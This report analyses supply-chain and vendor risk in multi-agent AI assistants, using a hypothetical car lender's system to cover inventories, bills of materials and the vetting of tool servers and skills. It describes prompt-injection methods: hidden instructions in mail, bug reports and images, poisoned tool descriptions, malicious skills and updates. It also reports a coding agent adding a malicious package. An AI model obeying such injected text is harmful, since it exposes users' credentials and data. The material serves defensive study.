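# Supply-chain and vendor risk in AI tools built from several models and sub-agents

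## How one AI tool comes to depend on many suppliers

Many AI products look like one program to their users but are built from parts made by different companies. A question to a bank's chat assistant may pass through AI models from two or three companies, several smaller programs that divide the work, and connections to databases and mail systems run by other firms. Supply-chain risk is the chance that a fault in, or an attack on, one of those parts harms the organisation using the product. The organisation's direct suppliers are called third parties, and their suppliers are called fourth parties. The organisation often does not know who its fourth parties are.

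An agent is usually the central part of such a system. A language model by itself only takes in and returns text, so it cannot look up a loan or send a letter. An agent connects the model to outside tools that can do these things, and uses them to pursue a goal for a user. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, defines agents in roughly this way and adds that the term has no settled meaning yet.

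### One request, step by step

A hypothetical lender collects payments on car loans, answers borrowers' questions and changes payment plans when borrowers have trouble paying. Its AI assistant has 26 components. A borrower who has just lost a job opens the chat window on the lender's website and asks to skip the next two payments.

The message goes first to the orchestrator, the agent that splits a task and hands the pieces to other agents. The lender's own engineers wrote it. It receives the whole conversation and everything the other agents report back, can start any of them, and sends the final answer. The orchestrator is a loop of ordinary code that needs a model to work, so the lender relies on model providers, companies that run or supply the AI models a product calls. It buys a large general model from Provider A and a smaller, cheaper one from Provider B. Provider A receives the borrower's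 message, the orchestrator's standing instructions and a description of everything the assistant can do.

The orchestrator reaches Provider A through a gateway, which is software that sends requests to several model providers through one interface and holds the keys to each. A key is a secret string that a provider uses to identify and bill a customer. The lender runs a free, open-source gateway on its own servers. LiteLLM is a real product of this type, and Badlani and Bansal (2026) report in *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* that it is present in roughly 36% of cloud environments. Every prompt and reply passes through the gateway, whichever agent sent the prompt. If Provider A stops responding, the gateway sends the request to the lender's third model, which the lender runs on its own machines. This model is open-weight, meaning that its publisher lets anyone download the trained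 model and run it.

Provider A's model returns a plan to check the account, decide whether the borrower qualifies, and write to the borrower. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general process, in which the model combines the request with retrieved documents, tool descriptions and earlier results, then proposes a series of actions. Checks may stop some of these actions. The rest run on real systems, and the model uses their output in the next round of planning.

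The orchestrator now hands the three pieces to three sub-agents. A sub-agent does one piece of a task, often with its own model, instructions and tools. The accounts sub-agent, also built by the lender, uses Provider B's model. It reads the loan through tool servers, which are programs that let an agent use an outside system, usually through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The lender's engineers wrote the server for the loan ledger, and the lender's payment processor supplies the one for payments. They show the sub-agent the balance, the payment history and the borrower's bank details. The sub-agent can also use the ledger server to move due dates and the payments server to cancel or collect a payment.

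The hardship sub-agent, also the lender's own, runs on Provider A's model. It fetches the borrower's termination letter through a storage company's tool server and a credit report through the credit bureau's. It also needs the lender's rules on missed payments, which are in a skill, a package of written instructions that teaches an agent a task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill at startup. When a task seems to match a skill, the model opens the skill's main instruction file, then any other files it needs. A skill can also contain a script, which the agent runs. A plain-text skill can't access data or act by itself, but the agent follows its instructions with all of the agent's own permissions.

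A software vendor supplies the letters sub-agent and runs it on servers rented from a cloud company. The sub-agent receives the borrower's name and address and the decision, and drafts a letter with Provider B's model, which it reaches through the lender's gateway. It sends the letter through an e-mail tool server that a volunteer developer wrote and published for free. It records the contact in the lender's customer-records system through a server from the company that sells that system.

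The assistant can access the mailbox and the customer-records system because a servicing manager once clicked "allow" in each. Each click created an OAuth grant, which is a user's standing permission for one application to act in another without the user's password. The mailbox grant lets the assistant read and send email from the whole shared servicing mailbox, which holds far more than this one borrower's letters. The Frontier Model Forum points out that OAuth's designers had in mind applications with predictable behaviour and a single identified user.

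The orchestrator collects the results and tells the borrower that the two payments have moved to the end of the loan. By then, eight outside companies have handled some of the borrower's data: the two model providers, the payment processor, the storage company, the credit bureau, the letters vendor, the customer-records company and the firm that hosts the mailbox. A ninth, the letters vendor's cloud company, is a fourth party.

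| Component | Number | In the lender's assistant | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 1 | Splits requests, answers the borrower | The lender |
| Sub-agents | 3 | Accounts; hardship; letters | The lender (accounts, hardship); a software vendor (letters) |
| Models | 3 | Large commercial; small commercial; open-weight fallback | Provider A; Provider B; the publisher of the open weights |
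| Gateway | 1 | Routes every model request, holds the keys | An open-source project |
| Tool servers | 6 | Ledger; payments; documents; credit reports; customer records; e-mail | The lender; payment processor; storage company; credit bureau; customer-records company; a volunteer developer |
| Skills | 10 | Four on the lender's own rules; three on using the payments, documents and customer-records servers; three on general tasks such as formatting letters | The lender (4); the companies behind those three servers (3); three strangers on a public registry (3) |
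| OAuth grants | 2 | Servicing mailbox; customer records | The servicing manager gave them; the mailbox host and the customer-records company enforce them |
| Total | 26 | | |

The lender's staff wrote eight of these components, outsiders supply sixteen, and two are permissions. Six of the outside suppliers have no agreement with the lender beyond the licence on a download: the open-weight publisher, the gateway project, the volunteer behind the e-mail server and the three skill authors. A purchasing department that worked from paid invoices would miss all six. (The machine-readable version of such a list, with versions and origins, is a bill of materials.)

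### Why anyone builds it this way

Cost is the most obvious reason to use models from several suppliers. Vercel, a web-hosting company, publishes traffic figures for its commercial gateway. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that in August 2026 open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill, but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending. An average token from a proprietary model therefore cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open-weight model. These figures cover one gateway's customers, who probably send their bulk work to the cheaper models, so the ratio doesn't measure the general difference in prices. But it explains why the lender pays for Provider A's model only where judgement matters and uses Provider B's for account look-ups.

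There are also technical reasons to divide the work. A model can attend to a limited amount of text at once, and *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) observes that each loaded skill takes up space that is also needed for the task's history, tool results and retrieved documents. A sub-agent that handles only letters does not need the credit report. Sub-agents can also work in parallel. Skills save labour because the lender writes its hardship rules once and any agent can load them, where it might otherwise build a separate agent for each kind of request.

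Another reason to add suppliers is to avoid depending on one provider. With a gateway and a second model in place, the lender can switch away from Provider A during an outage or after a price rise by changing a setting. But two providers now hold borrower data instead of one, and all model traffic depends on the gateway, a type of system that attackers have already breached elsewhere.

### How MCP and skills spread

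Both standards are young. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented MCP on 25 November 2024 as a replacement for the custom connection that each new data source then needed. In December 2025 the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Soria Parra and Delimarsky's *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026) counts more than 700 million downloads of its developer kits in the thirty days to 23 November 2026, up from just over 90 million in November 2025. Automated rebuilds inflate download counts, but actual use has also grown. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* listed 78,140 servers on 5 December 2026. It had install data for 24,806 of them,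 and ten servers accounted for about 65% of the measured installs.

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. Vercel (2026) announced in October that its registry, skills.sh, had reached one million skills in seven months, with nearly 280 million installs. The top 375 skills accounted for 62% of installs, and nearly half of all skills had exactly one install, according to *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026), which also cautions that Vercel is reporting on its own registry. Quasa's *Agent Skills Reached 3.8 Million Files* (2026) describes a dataset of skill files from public GitHub repositories in which 50.5% were verbatim copies. Buyers face risks from both popular and little-used skills. A flaw in a popular skill reaches many organisations at once, while a skill with one install has probably been read only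 by its author. Correcting an original skill also does not fix its copies.

### What each added part does to the risk

Vendor risk is the chance of harm from a supplier's breach, failure, change of terms or withdrawal. Suppose the lender had first written its letters from a template and later bought the letters sub-agent. It would then depend on a company that can be breached, raise its price or shut down, and on that company's cloud host. If the vendor withdraws, borrowers stop receiving letters even though the lender hasn't changed its code.

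Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs, and it can arise without an attacker or a failed supplier. The lender's open-weight fallback lowers its vendor risk but raises its model risk, because the lender tested its hardship sub-agent with Provider A's model. When Provider A goes down, the gateway switches to the fallback. The hardship skill allows two skipped payments "in any twelve months", but the fallback model interprets this as two per calendar year. It therefore approves a borrower who skipped two payments in November and asks to skip two more in January.

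The attack surface is every point at which an attacker could enter or influence a system. Before the lender added the e-mail tool server, a stranger could send text to the assistant only through the chat window. Now anyone who knows the servicing address can do so by e-mail. The danger is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that a model will read as data. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a message from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to collect sensitive mail and forward it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot enlarges this surface. Chu sorted 116 papers by the layer of the system they concern and by how fast the threat acts. Slow threats to the upper layers, which include coordination between agents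 and the market in outside tools, made up 6.3% of the classifications. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact share is uncertain, but the research gap is in the parts that the lender gets from others.

To judge which components matter most, an assessor needs to know not just their number but each one's reach, meaning everything an attacker could read or change after taking it over. The Frontier Model Forum ties a tool's risk to the data it can access, the state it can modify and its ability to communicate outside set boundaries. By that measure, the volunteer's free e-mail server deserves more attention than the credit bureau's expensive server, because the first gives access to a whole mailbox and the second only returns reports.

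### Where it differs from ordinary software

Ordinary programs also contain other people's work, but an engineer picks the libraries before release, the selection stays the same until the next release, and each library does what its code specifies. These three conditions hold less strictly in the lender's assistant.

The parts that handle a request are selected while it runs. A borrower who asks for a payoff figure sets off the accounts sub-agent and perhaps one skill, while the borrower who lost a job set off nearly every component. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software weaknesses, calls this dynamic runtime composition, and Badlani and Bansal say the traffic is invisible to most of the supply-chain security tools that companies already own. The lender's agents choose from a fixed set of 26 components, so only the selection varies. Badlani and Bansal's claim that the inventory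 changes with every invocation is therefore too strong for a system like the lender's, but it holds for agents that may search a registry and connect to servers they find there. In both cases, a test of one request is weak evidence about the next because, as Chen and colleagues put it, no bounded set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour under new inputs and combinations.

Much of what steers the assistant is plain text. Huang and colleagues analysed 84,200 skills from public GitHub repositories and found workflow instructions in 98.2% of them but code scripts in only 14.6%. A scanner that looks for vulnerable code would therefore find no script to examine in about 85% of these packages. The sample excludes skills with three or fewer recorded changes, so its results may not apply to the many that people write once and abandon. Only 35.2% of the sampled skills included any step for verifying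 results. A hardship skill without such a step would explain how to grant a deferral but not mention checking that the ledger had accepted it.

An agent can also follow instructions in outside text that nobody installed. Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer who asks an agent to summarise a project's bug reports. One report contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent carries out each step with the developer's own permissions, and the log shows tool calls that look legitimate. The attack does not require any faulty code.

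The assistant's behaviour can also change when nobody at the lender has changed anything. Since 24 November 2026, tool servers can deliver skills to Anthropic's Claude along with their tools. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) presents it as a convenience that these skills update with the server and users have nothing separate to install. If the lender's assistant accepts skills in this way, its payment processor could rewrite one sentence about refunds, and the assistant could handle refunds differently the same day. KIberblick's *MCP-Server liefern jetzt eigene Skills mit* (2026) reports that, as a safeguard in the specification, each skill comes with a manifest giving the size and checksum (a short fingerprint) of every file, and that an approval covers exactly that manifest. An altered file no longer matches what the lender approved.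 The checksum shows that the wording has changed, but someone still has to read the new wording to judge whether it is safe. The checksum also does not cover a model that a provider updates without changing its name, or the text that a tool returns when called.

Such edits tend to come in bursts. In the histories that Huang and colleagues reconstructed, 83.1% of successive changes to a skill came within a week of each other. An approval given only at purchase would soon have applied to an outdated version of the skill.

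## Listing every component and supplier

The lender needs a record of what it approved so that it can notice when a component has changed. The table of 26 components is too coarse for this. On the day a supplier announces a breach, staff must know which version of the component they run, what it can reach and who can switch it off. Building an inventory with that detail takes five steps: find the tools, record the facts about each one, trace the suppliers behind them, mark what arrives only at run time, and decide when to repeat the work.

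### Finding the tools in use

No single record shows every tool. The lender's code repositories show the packages its engineers installed, and the gateway's logs show every model that agents call through it. Neither shows tools that staff connected themselves, as one company's employee did with an AI product called Context.ai. To find those, the assessor has to open the administration pages of the mailbox and the customer-records system, which list the applications that hold OAuth grants. What the servicing manager approved with two clicks would appear there. Network logs can show traffic to model providers that bypasses the gateway, and agents' configuration files on staff laptops list the tool servers that the agents start.

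Suppliers also add AI to products that the lender already uses. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) calls these additions "inherited agents" and gives the example of Slack Code, which Salesforce launched in August 2026. A user tags a coding agent into a Slack conversation, and the agent reads the shared context, writes code and submits it for merging. A company that already had Slack made no new purchase, so its purchasing department had nothing to review. The lender therefore has to ask each software supplier whether its product now includes an agent, and ask again when the product changes.

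Evidence on how much organisations overlook is thin. The Hacker News article promotes a report from Reco, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the problem. In the environments covered by that report, roughly 1,280 outside products had AI built in, and about 282 of them (22%) were behind single sign-on, which gives staff one login for many applications. The login system does not show the other thousand or so, but some may still be on a purchasing list. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the innovation company Plexal and the Oxford research centre GCSCC, reports a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations before a workshop. Fourteen of them (78%) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, but everyone surveyed was interested enough in the subject to attend. Both figures suggest that gaps are common, but neither gives a rate that the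 lender could apply to itself.

### What to record about each component

The baseline for any software inventory is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published in July with 17 partner agencies. The guidance is not legally binding. Nine of its 17 data fields describe the inventory itself, including its author and date. The other eight describe each component: name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, a checksum and the method used to compute it. Where a value is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or withheld, so that a buyer knows which values to press the supplier for.

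These fields let staff match a component to a security notice. They don't cover who at the lender is responsible for the component, what data it handles or what it may change, so the lender has to add that information. For a tool server, the lender must add it for each tool, because one server usually offers several.

The largest study of such tools, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), gathered public tool servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry, covering November 2024 to February 2026. Removing duplicates, unstarred projects and entries that were not working servers left 19,388 of the 73,338 candidates. These servers had 177,436 tools, about nine each. A language model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Fourteen people checked 100 tools each and agreed with the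 model 81% of the time.

Stein could match 3,854 of the servers to download counts. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months, although they made up only 36% of published tools. Servers able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. However, Stein counted each download as a use of every tool on the server, when a download only shows that someone installed it. The data also leave out servers that a supplier hosts, such as the credit bureau's, and about 90% of server downloads were for software development. The figures are therefore weak evidence about a lender's back office. But they do show why an entry reading "payments server" is inadequate, because a tool that looks up a payment and a tool that collects one have very different consequences.

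A completed entry for the volunteer's e-mail server might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Among CISA's fields? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Shared-mailbox tool server, 1.4.2 | Yes |
| Producer | One volunteer, known only by a GitHub user name | Yes |
| Identifier | Package name and version in the public Python registry | Yes |
| Licence | Open source; no support agreement | Yes |
| Checksum | SHA-256 value of the installed package | Yes |
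| Dependencies | The MCP Python kit and 38 other packages, with versions, in a linked list | Yes |
| Owner at the lender | Head of loan servicing | No |
| Used by | Letters sub-agent | No |
| Tools | Search mail, read mail (perception); send mail (action) | No |
| Permission | Servicing manager's OAuth grant: read and send, whole mailbox | No |
| Data | All borrower correspondence, with attachments | No |
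| Fourth parties | Maintainers of the 39 packages; six unknown | No |
| Arrives at run time | Tool descriptions, sent whenever an agent connects | No |
| Last checked | 1 December 2026; again at any change of checksum | No |

The letters sub-agent only needs to send mail, but the permission granted also lets it read the whole mailbox. This excess is easy to see when the server's entry lists both the permission and the sub-agent that uses the server.

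### Bills of materials for AI

CISA's fields suit packages of code. Models need more, and official support for listing them is recent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces it to 2023, when CISA wrote that software bills of materials should capture AI models and their dependencies. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what such a bill should contain. It has 50 elements in seven clusters:

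- the bill itself, including its author, date and signature
- the whole system, including how data flows between its parts and to outside services
- each model, including its version, producer, training method, licence and checksum
- the datasets, including where they came from and how sensitive they are
- the infrastructure the system runs on
- security controls and certifications
- measures of security and performance

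CISA's July document adds no elements for AI and points readers to the G7 list.

The lender could fill in these elements much better for some models than for others. It downloads its open-weight fallback, so its engineers can compute a checksum and detect any change to the file. The entry would be weakest for Provider A's model, which makes the assistant's most important judgements. The lender never receives that model, and the G7 group says to enter the checksum as unknown in that case.

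Two file formats dominate, SPDX and CycloneDX, and CISA advises organisations to accept either. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and is an ISO standard, while CycloneDX comes from OWASP and is an Ecma standard. CISA has dropped a third format, SWID tags, because few tools support it. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the core capabilities of the two formats as comparable and says that organisations usually choose between them according to their own priorities.

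SPDX and CycloneDX differ more in how they handle AI. SPDX 3.0 has dedicated profiles for models and datasets, but Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026), in *AIGen*, found few tools that fill them in automatically, and built one. CycloneDX records a model like any other component, with its licence, documentation and links. An OWASP tool can generate this record from a model's page on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used this tool and explains that the tool draws on publicly available information, such as the model's own documentation. If the publisher didn't document the training data, the record will lack it too.

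Researchers have extended both CycloneDX and SPDX. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared its own list of security evidence with both formats, found minimal overlap with CycloneDX 1.6 and chose SPDX 3.0 as its first export format. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) chose CycloneDX for an inventory of skills that records each skill's checksum, declared permissions and dependencies, because companies' existing vulnerability-management software can read it. Neither format covers agents well, so the lender would do best to pick whichever one its scanner already reads.

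The gaps concern the text that steers an agent. Chu points out that an agent's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, its initial memory and the tool servers it connects to, which can insert new instructions while it runs. Chu proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" to cover these, but it has no standard or working tool. MCP Pitfall Lab, a research project on tool servers, has its own bill of materials. CISA allows a bill of materials to leave out files that contain no code, so a supplier could omit every plain-text skill and still meet the minimum. The G7 group considered adding a system's level of autonomy, which would help in judging how much damage a compromise could do. It left this out, noting that countries may handle the matter differently.

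### Tracing the suppliers' suppliers

For each supplier, the lender should ask which companies host its service, which models it calls and whose code it contains. Plexal and GCSCC warn that customers can't see several layers of these dependencies in ready-made AI services. CISA's 2021 version called only for direct dependencies, while the 2026 version also calls for the components inside components, with no minimum depth.

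That works for software the lender installs, but less well for a hosted service such as the letters sub-agent. CISA says hosted software changes so often that a new bill of materials for each change could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. A lender can more practically ask the letters vendor for a list of the companies that store or process borrower data, and for notice when that list changes.

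Sorting the finished list by fourth party shows which names recur. If the same cloud company hosts both the letters vendor and Provider B, one outage there would stop letters and account look-ups, although the lender deals with two separate firms.

### What arrives only at run time

Staff can list the 26 components in advance, but not the exact content of material that reaches the assistant from outside while it works, such as the tool descriptions a server sends. For this material, the inventory should name the source, and the assistant's logs should record what arrived and when, with a checksum.

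Stein's example of a typical installation command requests the latest version of Playwright, a server for controlling a web browser. The same command may install different code on a fresh machine in December than it did in November, so an inventory that lists only the command would not show which code ran.

### When to refresh the list, and why to keep old copies

CISA recommends a new bill of materials for every new version of the software, and a corrected one when the author finds an error. The lender should also update its list when it finds a new OAuth grant, an unfamiliar destination in the network logs or a changed checksum. Scheduled updates alone would be too slow for skills, which often change again within a week. A full search every quarter is still worthwhile, because a tool that staff connected on their own may not produce any of these signs.

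Old copies of the list matter as much as the current one. On 12 May 2026 attackers uploaded a malicious version, 2.4.6, of the Python package developers use to call models from Mistral, a French AI company. According to Mistral (2026), it was available for about three hours. When a program on a Linux machine loaded the package, hidden code downloaded a second program that collected passwords and keys. The attack had begun with TanStack, an outside software package, and spread through a developer's infected device. Mistral's customers faced a danger from a fourth party that many had probably never heard of. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) records that version 2.4.6 matched no code in Mistral's repository and that the upload had bypassed the normal release process.

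If a company installed version 2.4.6 that night and upgraded the next morning, its current inventory would look clean, even though the attackers might already have its keys. Mistral therefore told customers to search running software, caches, saved system images and lockfiles (records of the exact package versions a program installs).

The same attack shows the value of precise entries. LiteLLM, the open-source gateway, can send requests to Mistral's models, so a search for "Mistral" would have flagged it. But LiteLLM's *Security Update* explains that the gateway sends ordinary web requests to Mistral and never installs the Python package, so the malicious code could not run through it. A company whose list included package names and versions could have cleared its gateway in minutes, but with only "Mistral" on the list, it might have spent the day replacing every key the gateway held. LiteLLM's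 assurance covers only its own code, and the company advised users to check whether they had installed the package separately for another program.

### The chance that at least one component fails

Suppose each of the lender's 26 components has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. The chance that none is compromised is 0.99^26, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one compromise is about 23%. The chance of two or more is just under 3%.

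The 1% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.5% per component the chance of at least one compromise is 12%, and at 2% it is 41%. Rates would also differ between components, since a volunteer's e-mail server and a credit bureau's server get very different levels of care. Suppose the six components whose suppliers have no agreement with the lender each had a 3% chance and the other twenty each had a 0.4% chance. The average would still be 1% and the total would still be about 23%, but those six would account for more than two-thirds of the expected compromises. Assuming equal rates therefore has little effect on the total, but it hides where the lender should focus its effort.

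Assuming that components fail independently is more misleading. The lender's six tool servers come from six different sources, but all of them may contain the same MCP software kit. Suppose each server still has a 1% yearly chance of compromise, and half of that chance comes from a flaw in the kit that would expose all six at once. If the servers were independent, the chance of all six being compromised in one year would be one in a trillion. With the shared kit, it is about one in 200. The chance of at least one compromise among the 26 components falls slightly, to 21%, because failures now tend to happen together, so that percentage alone doesn't show the much higher risk of losing all six servers.

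### One flaw in many products

A flaw in the MCP kit, which Anthropic publishes so that developers don't have to write the protocol's code themselves, came to light in April 2026. One of the kit's functions starts a tool server on the same machine by running a command taken from the settings, without restricting what that command can be. If a product lets users edit those settings, a user can run any command on the machine. OX Security, the security vendor that investigated the flaw, lists ten affected products in its disclosure, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, and only three had been patched at the time. In one of the ten, the coding tool Windsurf, hidden text that the agent read could trigger the flaw without any action by the user.

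OX puts the scale at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers. The server figure is an upper estimate; OX counted just over 7,000 publicly accessible servers. The download figure appears to be the sum of downloads for several packages. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, on a security blog, lists 73 million for the Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a total of 152 million. Such a sum can count the same installation more than once, and it includes many programs whose settings no outsider can edit.

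According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour expected, declined to change it and said developers were responsible for checking the input. There is a case for this, because a tool that starts programs has to run commands, and the kit is safe when only a trusted operator writes them. But every developer must then add the same protection separately. Several did not add it, and OX got around the filter in one product, Flowise.

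LiteLLM was among the ten, although the attack on Mistral's package a month later did not affect it. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), the company's chief executive and technology chief, report in *Security Update* that an attacker needed a valid key to the gateway. The first stable version with the fix, 1.83.7, accepts only seven known launch programs unless an operator adds others. A lender that used LiteLLM could tell whether its gateway had the fix by checking the version number. But Anthropic left the kit unchanged, so no single update would protect the lender's tool servers. Its staff would have to use the dependency lists to find every product that contains the kit, then check who can edit the settings in each.

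## Vetting tools, skills and packages

A component can have a complete entry in the lender's inventory and still be malicious, so someone has to check what each component does before the lender installs it and again whenever it changes. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications has a separate category, ASI04, for risks in the supply chain of tools, skills, packages and models that agents load.

### How a component causes harm

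An agent chooses tools by reading the descriptions that tool servers send, so whoever writes a description can influence the agent. A description might falsely claim, for example, that every document search requires the borrower's bank details. Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* that a poisoned description can work even if the agent never runs the component, because the model has already read the text while choosing.

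Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, measured how often attacks through tool servers succeed. They built servers for email, document and cryptocurrency work, deliberately left common mistakes in them, and attacked agents running on four older OpenAI models. A program judged the results from the log of tool calls, not from the agents' own accounts. Across 2,579 completed runs, 31.9% of attacks succeeded. Misleading tool descriptions worked in 22.6% of runs, malicious servers in 34.5%, and instructions hidden in images in 38.7%. Newer models and better servers would give different rates. But vetting can't stop the image attacks, because a borrower could upload a scanned letter with hidden instructions to a sound document server.

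Skills give attackers more opportunity than tool descriptions do, because they consist mostly of instructions for the agent to follow. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills and catalogued 632 weaknesses in them. The instruction files contained 84.2% of the weaknesses, and executable code only 8.5%. Some attackers hid text in comments or invisible characters. One skill, named "email", secretly sent a copy of every message to the skill's author.

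Many malicious skills disguise the harmful step as setup. An agent in the middle of a task can mistake password collection for login setup. *MalSkillBench* (2026) drew 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and 607 of them (86.3%) required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A few large campaigns produced most of this sample, so other attackers may prefer other methods. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes 82 skills with hidden payloads, 34 of them malicious installers.

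Agents that write software also install packages, and attackers have begun to target them. In April 2026 the security company ReversingLabs published research on PromptMink, a campaign it attributes to the North Korean group Famous Chollima. In the commentary *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, the company's Mario Vuksan (2026) explains that the attackers wrote documentation more to persuade AI coding assistants than human developers. In one case, a coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading project. ReversingLabs sells package inspection, and a single case does not show how often agents make this mistake. The lender's engineers would face the same risk if they used a coding agent to maintain the orchestrator.

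A model file can also contain a program. Developers often save models in Python's pickle format, which can include commands that the computer runs when it opens the file. According to *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a model with malicious commands usually still works normally, so nobody notices that the commands have stolen cloud credentials or installed remote-control software. The lender faces this risk only with its open-weight fallback, the one model it downloads.

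### When a trusted component changes

Any of these components can be harmless when the lender approves it and become malicious later. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email, and its developers publish an official tool server on GitHub. In September 2025 a developer using the name phanpak published a copy under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Koi Security, which found the problem, reports that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, had one extra line of code that added the developer's address as a hidden recipient of every outgoing email. Emails still reached their intended recipients, so users saw nothing wrong.

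ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. Koi Security, however, describes a tool that developers had come to trust in their daily work. If ThaiCERT's date is right, few users can have known the package for long, and a rule against installing packages less than a month old would have kept it out. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports 1,500 downloads a week, while Paubox, an email security company, counts 1,643 in total. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove copies already running. A company could check its inventory against OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public malware record, which lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16.

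Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, call this weakness the tool update gap. They wrote harmless tools, installed them in seven agent frameworks (including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), and then released malicious updates. Each update kept the tool's name, description and normal function but also did something the user had not requested, such as sending out a fake credential, placing an order on a test service or overwriting a file. The unauthorised action succeeded in 97.6% of attempts, and the user's own task succeeded in 95.9%. The permissions that users had granted to the old code carried over to the new code.

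The 97.6% is the success rate once a user has adopted a malicious update, not the chance of receiving one. Two comparisons in the study explain the high rate. In the main test, malicious code in an update succeeded every time, while an update that only added instructions to the tool's description succeeded in 20.2% of attempts, because it worked only if the model followed them. The researchers also added a code review before first use, which blocked the malicious code in all 105 rounds when they submitted it at that stage. The same code succeeded as an update because nobody repeated the review.

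Individual products have had the same gap. Datadog Security Labs' *npm supply chain attacks, Amazon Bedrock security, and MCP vulnerabilities* describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor, CVE-2025-54136. After a user approved a harmless file, an attacker could change it to run a malicious command, and Cursor would not ask for approval again.

### How common malicious skills and unsafe servers are

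Published rates of unsafe skills range from 0.16% to more than a third, mainly because the studies count different things. Liu and colleagues, who reported the lowest rate, collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026 and used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each one in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and 762 showed at least one warning sign, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers reviewed the 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, and the registries removed them all.

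The true share is probably higher, and the researchers call their count a lower bound. They reviewed 413 of the suspicious skills that the trial runs had not confirmed, and 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not gone off within the 60-second limit. If every skill of that kind were malicious, the overall rate would be about 4%, although many may be harmless. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. When the team reran the published detection software on the 57 of the 157 confirmed skills they had recovered, it detected only six. Some of the attackers' servers may have gone offline by then, which would have left the software less to observe.

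Wang and colleagues also ran their own scanner, MalSkills, on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and human reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious, or 0.27% of all the skills scanned. The registries had not yet responded. The reviewers confirmed 230 malicious skills among 37,858 from ClawHub (0.6%) and seven among 30,789 from skills.sh (0.02%). Both registries already scanned their skills.

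Much higher percentages usually include careless mistakes and features that could be risky. Shen and colleagues cite a scan of 3,984 ClawHub skills that found at least one security issue in 36.82% of them. A skill that reads a password, for example, may only need it to log in somewhere. When Liu and colleagues tested scanners that only read the files, at most 1.1% of the skills flagged by the best scanner were malicious.

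The lender uses three skills written by strangers. If 0.27% of skills are malicious, the chance that at least one of the three is malicious is about 0.8%, and at 4% it is about 12%. Both estimates assume that the lender chose at random, but attackers copy popular skills to attract users. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the security company Zenity found cloned skills to which attackers later added code for stealing credentials. One family of these clones had 1.7 million downloads, so a high download count is poor evidence of safety. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a count for one popular agent, OpenClaw. Neither the download figure nor this count shows what share of skills are malicious.

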